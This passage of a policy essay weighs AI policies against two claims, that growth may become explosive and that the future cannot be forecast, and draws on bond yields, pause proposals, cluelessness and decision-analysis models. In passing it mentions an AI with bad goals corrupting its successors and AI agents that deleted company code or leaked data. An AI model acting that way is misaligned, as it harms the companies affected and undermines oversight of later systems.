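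Their argument is convincing against a confident expectation of explosive growth, but much weaker against a modest chance of it. The yields below are for a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end, when growth might jump from 2 to 30 percent after 15 years. They come from the formula behind the rule, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.

| Chance that growth jumps | Real yield on the 30-year bond |
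|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

The bond's fixed payment would be worth very little to people who had become enormously rich, so its price depends almost entirely on the possibility that growth stays ordinary. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth would matter a great deal to a government, but it changes the yield by only a third of a percentage point.

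Halperin similarly concludes only that markets aren't pricing in 30 percent growth with strong confidence. He says 5 percent growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates, which had risen by 3 or 4 percentage points since the pandemic for other reasons.

#### Whose growth counts

The formula assumes that the people who buy bonds share in the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper in which Maresca drops that assumption. There, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

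This is close to the reverse of his 2025 result, where the rush for wealth raised one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, from about 3 percent without it. He derived these opposite predictions from different assumptions about who receives the gains, which makes any single reading of bond yields doubtful.

The bond market data are puzzling too. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

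A version of the formula with γ = 2 implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if good news about AI progress made investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. The gains may go to rich households that save most of them, or to people who don't set bond prices. Kung and Paron also question the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Kung's explanation is that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer.

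*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the same method. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would fit the idea that who receives the gains matters, but doesn't establish it.

#### Rates in 2026

Long-term real rates rose in 2026. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.47 percent in February and 2.97 percent in August, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). By mid-November, 10- and 30-year real yields were the highest in more than two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026).

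The half-point rise between the two auctions has plenty of ordinary causes. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6 percent of output. Heavy borrowing to build data centres raises rates today, whether or not the data centres produce explosive growth. If fear or hope of an explosion were the only cause, the rise would correspond, in the calculation above, to the chance of one going from zero to about 14 percent.

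Robin Brooks, an economist who blames public debt for rising yields, used a fall in AI shares to test whether AI borrowing was driving them up. If it were, yields should have fallen when investors began to doubt the AI boom. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) found that yields hardly moved. Ten days later, in *The Fed Is Making a Terrible Mistake*, Brooks (2026) attributed the latest rise in yields to cheaper oil, which lowered expected inflation while talk of tighter Federal Reserve policy kept ordinary interest rates up.

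Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, is more optimistic and thinks traders expect better growth. But even he describes an economy in which incomes and spending rise by about 7 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. A real yield near 3 percent fits ordinary growth well and is also consistent with a small chance of much faster growth.

### Limits on speed itself

Other proposals would slow AI progress directly. Ord lists caps on how much AI capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses when it reaches set levels, and bans on some ways of using AI to improve AI. Laws, industry standards or a company's own rules could impose them.

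The case for such limits is that automated research would probably speed up the sources of risk more than the protections against it. Capabilities might improve faster than safety research, a company's deliberation or the public's understanding. Larger jumps between releases would give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. If AI systems build their successors, one system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all later ones. All of these dangers could arise without a blow-up, and the last could arise at any speed.

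A monthly cap on progress is hard to define because its effect depends on the scale used to measure progress. The time horizons METR measures now rise by about 21 percent a month, so a cap of 20 percent would hold progress just below its present pace. But if regulators used the logarithm of the time horizon in minutes, the same progress would count as a rise of less than 3 percent, and the cap would have no effect. Companies could also improve abilities that the chosen test doesn't measure.

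A compulsory three-month pause before each new generation of AI would set a minimum generation time, and Ord's theorem then rules out a blow-up regardless of how capability is measured. The pause wouldn't limit how much each generation improves, so there could still be four very large jumps a year.

Competition is probably the most serious obstacle to a pause. At today's pace, a company that pauses for two months while its rival continues falls behind by a factor of about 1.5 in time horizon, and at ten times the pace, by a factor of 47. A company acting alone would therefore lose the most ground by pausing when the case for a pause was strongest, so rivals would need to agree on rules beforehand and be able to check that the others were following them.

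Slower progress also delays benefits, such as treatments for people who are ill now. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would bring distinctive problems, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress. If institutions could use AI to make good decisions much faster, there would be less need to hold the technology back. There is no evidence yet that they can make good decisions at ten times their usual pace, which is a reason to prepare workable limits even if nobody uses them for now.

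### What to measure, and what would change the conclusions

If growth becomes explosive, which policies make sense depends on r, σ and the generation time. Someone who believed only that the future is unpredictable would have little reason to measure them.

Generation time is probably the easiest of the three to measure. A company knows when it began designing a model, when training ended and when the model started helping with the next one, so measuring it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report these times, especially for a model's main training run and for the later training that rewards correct answers. Falling generation times would also give early warning without relying on a capability score.

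To estimate r, researchers need to know how much progress came from extra research effort and how much from extra chips. The best evidence would be an experiment in which a company gave automated researchers different amounts of computing power for the same problem and recorded how much efficiency improved with each amount. To estimate σ, they could look for work in which one task has already become a hundred times cheaper, because in the earlier table different values of σ give clearly different results only after a drop that large.

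If r is about 1, even good data may not show whether progress will accelerate. The table therefore lists results clear enough to remove the main case for each policy.

| Policy | Speed it needs | Result that would remove the main case |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up institutions | A few years of much faster technical progress | Slow experiments keep research near its present pace, or existing institutions already keep up by using AI |
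| Preventing one company or state from pulling far ahead | Large gains within the leader's head start | Rivals copy each advance within days, or progress stops before the gap becomes dangerous |
| Shifting taxes from wages to capital or owners' consumption | None in particular | σ stays below 1 and people keep some essential tasks, so wages hold their share of income |
| Using real interest rates as an alarm | Growth well above 10 percent, expected with confidence | Bond buyers don't share in the gains, so rates need not rise with expected growth |
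| Capping monthly gains or requiring pauses | A few years of faster AI progress | Safety research and oversight speed up at least as much as capabilities |
| Restricting automated AI research because of its speed | A large speed-up, temporary or lasting | r is well below 1 and the initial burst is small, or a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents both |

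## What follows if the future cannot be forecast

Speed-based policies all depend on predicting something about what faster growth would do. If the strong unforecastability claim is true, and nobody can know anything important about the world after superhuman AI, then nobody can tell whether it would be best to build such AI sooner, later or never. Anyone who concludes that we should stop is assuming that the unknown world is probably worse than this one, while anyone who concludes that we should hurry is assuming that it is probably better. The strong claim rules out both assumptions, so it gives no reason to stop or to hurry.

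Bostrom wrote in 1998 that anyone convinced of such radical scepticism about forecasting would see no point in trying to bring about a good singularity instead of a bad one, because nobody could predict how present actions would affect the world after it.

The argument covers only effects after the singularity. A believer in the strong claim could still rank actions by their effects before it, such as how many people they employ or how much electricity they use. Research into making superhuman AI safe would then look like a waste of money, because it costs a definite amount now and nobody can estimate its benefits. Few people who call the future unknowable seem to want that result.

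### Cluelessness

Philosophers have asked a similar question about ordinary actions. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes who meets whom that day, which changes which children people conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants ever do. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't reliably cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, which could easily outweigh the help to the old lady.

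Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The two possibilities cancel in the expected value (the average of possible results, weighted by their probabilities), leaving only the foreseeable benefit.

The philosopher James Lenman had objected that such reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring one over another. This principle can give contradictory answers. If someone takes a book from a shelf you have never seen, the chance that its cover is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but considers mirror-image stories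 a clear case where it works.

Treating options as mirror images doesn't help much with superhuman AI. It would work for a choice between two laboratories if we knew nothing relevant about either, but it doesn't work for the choice between building superhuman AI and not building it, because only building it leads to the unknown world. A forecaster who gave "better" and "worse" equal chances would also have to say how much better or worse, which raises the problem of the book covers again.

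Greaves finds a more serious problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reason to think one action has better long-run effects, some reason to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that saves children's lives by giving out bednets against malaria. Saving them probably changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

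Much of AI policy has this structure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Making it widely available has the opposite advantages and risks.

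Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that, with equal stakes on both sides, the chance that wide release does more good than restriction could be anything from 40 to 60 percent. A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both. A restrictive rule forbids an option if an alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it permits neither. Neither rule would help a government choose. Greaves also allows that the sceptics may be right that people should settle on one probability and act on it.

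*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Hilary Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes. The problem would then affect everyday acts like helping an old lady across the road as well as AI policy, so it would give no special reason to give up on planning for a singularity.

### Choosing without a single forecast

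The weak unforecastability claim, that forecasts will become less reliable and won't reach as far ahead, is more useful to policymakers. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) develops a method for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be.

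Robust decision making aims to improve decisions rather than predictions, according to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025). A computer first generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one possible strategy. Analysts then look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of these futures, even if it is the best choice in none of them.

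A small invented example shows why this can work. A policy's regret in a given future is how far its result falls short of the best result any of the policies would have achieved in that future.

| Policy | Result if the AI is harmless | Result if it is harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere at once | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Deploy in stages | 80 | −10 | 20 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 100 |

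Deploying in stages is never the best policy in hindsight, but its largest regret is only 20. It also has the highest expected value if the chance that the AI is harmless is between about 11 and 82 percent, so two people could disagree about that chance by 60 percentage points and still both choose to deploy in stages.

Lempert and his colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy held up across all their scenarios. They had more success with a strategy that set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost exceeded a limit. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls this limit a safety valve. The strategy performed well over a wide range of futures by four different standards for a desirable future. The researchers then asked colleagues to invent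 surprises and tested the strategy against them.

They offered this as a demonstration, not as advice on the environment. Its main weakness is that a strategy is robust only across the futures that someone has put into the computer. Inventing surprises widens that set, but it still leaves out the possibilities no one has imagined, which is the kind of ignorance that worried Vinge. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes using these methods for AI. However, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* describes today's AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive", so nobody has yet shown that an AI policy is robust in the sense Lempert and his colleagues intended.

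### Acting now or waiting

Waiting is the most common response to uncertainty, and economists have worked out when it makes sense. The OECD defines quasi-option value, a form of option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 and assumed that information about an irreversible development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead with it.

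In a simple model, a government must choose between two courses, such as restricting or supporting a new kind of AI system. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the government acts now, it can only guess, so it is right half the time and gains 50 on average.

If it waits, there is a chance p that the choice will still be open, and a chance q that by then it will have learned the right answer. If the choice has closed, the government gets nothing. If it is open, the government gets 100 when it knows the answer and 50 on average when it still has to guess, which makes 100q + 50(1 − q), or 50 + 50q. Waiting therefore pays

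p(50 + 50q)

This is more than 50 when p(1 + q) is greater than 1. Being unable to forecast the future lowers q. Explosive growth lowers p because a rival may take an unbeatable lead, or people may come to depend on the system, before the government decides.

| Case | p | q | p(1 + q) | Waiting pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, and the answer is likely to become clear | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 72 | Wait |
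| Explosive growth, and the answer is likely to become clear | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 40 | Act now |
| Ordinary growth, and the answer will probably stay hidden | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 47 | Act now |

An unforecastable future is a reason to wait only if our ignorance is likely to end. In the last case, where both claims are true, p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, and waiting yields only 26. This result is surprising because people often treat an unforecastable future as a reason to wait.

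*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same pattern in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is better when learning is slow and the climate might soon pass a tipping point.

The result also depends on how bad a mistake is. If the wrong choice loses 100 instead of gaining nothing, a guess is worth 0 on average. A government that waits and learns nothing can then decline to choose, so waiting is worth 100pq on average. In the last case that is 4.5, which is better than acting now. This assumes that losing the chance to choose does no harm, which may be true for a company that misses the chance to launch a product but is false for a government that loses the chance to stop a dangerous one.

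#### Learning by doing

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without deploying the AI. For these harms, q is close to zero as long as everyone waits, and Gans concludes that slowing down doesn't make sense, though he adds that this depends on whether people can later withdraw the AI or fix the damage.

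A trial can make waiting more valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, wait, or pay a limited amount for a pilot and then decide. In the last case above, suppose a pilot costs 5 and raises q from 0.05 to 0.6. Waiting with the pilot then yields 67, compared with 50 from acting now.

Being able to undo an action has a similar effect. If a government acts now and can switch with probability s once it learns the answer, it gets 50 + 50sq. This ignores any losses in the meantime. In the first case, acting now beats waiting if s is above about 73 percent.

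*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that a new technology should generally be adopted more slowly if it grows faster, provided the damage from a disaster would be large. This seems to contradict the act-or-wait model. In the paper's economy, the technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that adopted it could then be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. For example, if the chance that a disaster is on its way starts at 50 percent, and it would take ten years on average to appear, then after ten years without one the chance is down to 27 percent. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Faster growth is a reason for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in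 the future.

The two models differ because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can always adopt the technology later. That sets p to 1, which makes waiting the better choice for any q above zero. The assumption is reasonable for one country deciding how to use a technology in its schools, but much less so for a company or state in a race. They also assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology, an assumption Gans rejects.

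*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology that may be good or bad, and it cares less than society does about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm privately knows. Among the policies that match this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

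This is a strong argument for caps that respond to evidence, but it assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, both of which are difficult for AI.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under many of his assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to move quickly to human-level AI and then wait briefly before full deployment. In the act-or-wait model, this makes sense if q is highest near the end, when researchers have the actual system to study. The risk, as with any late decision, is that p may be lowest then. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His recommendation relies on estimates of safety progress and future benefits, which could not be made if the strong unforecastability claim were true.

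### Rules that respond to measurements

A rule can take effect on a chosen date or when a measurement reaches a set threshold. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is easy to understand, but people have to forecast when they will be ready in order to choose a good one.

A rule triggered by a measured capability needs no such forecast. If a legislature in March 2025 had used METR's older trend to predict when AI could do 27-hour tasks, and had set a rule to start on that date, the rule would have started about sixteen months too late. A rule tied to the measurement would have started on time.

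The trigger still has to allow for delay. If a rule takes a year to put into practice, time horizons will grow tenfold during that year at today's pace. A trigger meant to prepare for a danger expected at 27 hours should therefore be set at 2.7 hours. If the doubling time were half as long, time horizons would grow a hundredfold and the trigger would have to be set at 16 minutes, so many ordinary systems would meet it. Under explosive growth, capability triggers work well only if the response is ready in advance and can start within weeks.

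In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a warning system of this kind that they are building. It is meant to show when AI agents have crossed the thresholds needed for major effects in different fields. They stress that it is meant to measure the present, not predict the future, and that crossing a threshold doesn't always lead to the effect. This suggests using a low threshold to trigger closer testing and a higher one to trigger restrictions.

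They also think that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's first essay, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. One successful forecast is weak evidence, and good forecasters have badly underestimated AI capability since 2022. But few observers expected so many people to take up AI companions, and many expected AI to disrupt elections in ways that have not happened.

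Capability tests can't detect surprises like these, so governments also need reports of what goes wrong in use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a duty to report harmful incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from the news, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives examples of incidents that could be reported, including AI agents that deleted companies' code or leaked sensitive information. Jackson expects many more, because AI is entering systems that are already complicated and closely connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such systems have "normal accidents", which no safety device can entirely prevent because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. If Perrow is right, people will learn about some dangers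 only from small accidents. Reporting those accidents helps if the reports arrive before large accidents happen, and fast growth leaves less time for that.

Rules should also change when the evidence does. A review clause requires lawmakers to reconsider a rule after a set period, much as the environmental strategy of Lempert and his colleagues adjusted policy every year. If technological progress sped up tenfold, a yearly review would cover what is now a decade of change. Lawmakers could instead require a review each time AI time horizons grow tenfold. At today's pace, that would mean one review a year, but reviews would become more frequent if progress accelerated.

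Reviewing a decision achieves little if nobody can undo it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded. An unpredictable future therefore favours starting with the more reversible step, even if the irreversible one looks slightly better on current evidence.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main policy should be resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. So they look for measures that would help even if their own view of AI were wrong. These "no regret" policies include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, a free press, and help for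 defenders who want to use AI against cyberattacks.

Wide access to powerful AI is not on that list. They favour it for now, because it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. But they acknowledge that it might make a superintelligence harder to control, and say that governments should be ready to change course. Changing course would only partly reverse wide access, since governments can't take back models that people have already copied.

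In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to the best AI models gains a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind. That may be long enough for software companies to patch flaws that a leading model has found, but not for most hospitals to replace old computers. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should spend the time and money on defences, which they say governments have neglected partly because the work requires many agencies to cooperate.

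*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences must not fall behind while adversaries use AI to attack. We would expect a robust policy to win support from people with opposite premises. But the agreement here is only partial, because the paper also argues that the West should keep control of the technology's direction, which fits poorly with making powerful models available to everyone.

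Resilience is weakest against a very fast explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such scenarios and expect AI's economic effects to spread slowly, which would leave time to adapt. If they are wrong about the speed, existing defences would still help, but any that take ten years to build would come too late. The possibility of explosive growth is therefore a reason to start first on the defences that take longest to build.

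### Research that would extend foresight

Unforecastability is also a reason to study how far ahead people can forecast. Forecasting tournaments could measure this prediction horizon directly by using the same kinds of questions for many periods ahead. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Suppose that on questions about AI adoption, where half the answers turn out to be yes, forecasters average 0.10 six months ahead, 0.18 two years ahead and 0.25 five years ahead. Their prediction horizon would then be between two and five years.

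Separate estimates of how far ahead capability, adoption and social effects can be forecast would be more useful than one figure for "AI". They would show where a rule can safely rely on a forecast and where it has to respond to measurements. But testing ten-year forecasts in a tournament takes ten years, and under explosive growth the results might reflect a slower pace of change that no longer holds.

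Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as the number of serious incidents with and without a reporting law. Forecasting tournaments can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. They could partly solve this by asking about many similar decisions in different places, since some places will adopt the policy and others will not.

AI forecasters might extend these horizons, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast political events such as elections much better than trained teams of people with simple tools, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, q has an upper limit on such questions, however capable AI becomes.

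The most valuable research may be on giving AI systems known goals. If developers could reliably give a system a goal and confirm that it had it, people could predict some results of its work without predicting its decisions, as a chess spectator can expect the stronger player to win without predicting the moves. They would still need to check for side effects. Limiting what a system can do, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more practical, would also help by ruling out some outcomes whatever the system's goals.

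### Policies sorted by claim

The two claims conflict most clearly over when to commit to rules. If growth may become explosive, governments should agree on rules before someone gains a decisive lead, but detailed rules written that early will probably be wrong if the future is hard to forecast. A government can reduce this conflict by settling the procedure now and the details later. It could decide who measures AI capability, what result triggers a response, who has the power to act and how soon they must review what they did.

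| Policy | Claim it rests on | Effect of the other claim | Does it hold under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up institutions | Explosive growth | Unforecastability strengthens it, since quick decisions also help with surprises | Yes |
| Capping or pausing AI progress | Explosive growth | Unforecastability weakens it, unless people use the time to learn or build defences | In part |
| Delay until a fixed date | Explosive growth | Unforecastability removes the reason for choosing that date | No |
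| Detailed permanent rules now | Explosive growth | Unforecastability makes the details likely to be wrong | No |
| Shifting taxes from wages to owners | Neither. It depends on σ. | Explosive growth makes it more urgent, and unforecastability is a reason to keep the rates adjustable | Yes, if machines easily replace workers |
| Waiting for better evidence | Neither. It needs p(1 + q) above 1. | Explosive growth lowers p, and unforecastability lowers q | No |
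| Capability triggers | Unforecastability | Explosive growth requires lower triggers and a response prepared in advance | Yes, with preparation |
| Incident reporting | Unforecastability | Explosive growth requires reports within days | Yes |
| Review clauses | Unforecastability | Explosive growth makes fixed intervals too long | Yes, if tied to measured progress |
| Pilots and reversible steps | Unforecastability | Explosive growth may close the choice before a pilot ends | In part |
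| General resilience | Unforecastability | Explosive growth favours defences built beforehand | Yes |
| Wide access to powerful AI | Unforecastability, with slow growth | Explosive growth could make it a serious and permanent mistake | No |
| Forecasting tournaments | Unforecastability | Explosive growth makes long-range results arrive too late | In part |
| AI systems with known goals | Both | Each claim strengthens the case | Yes |
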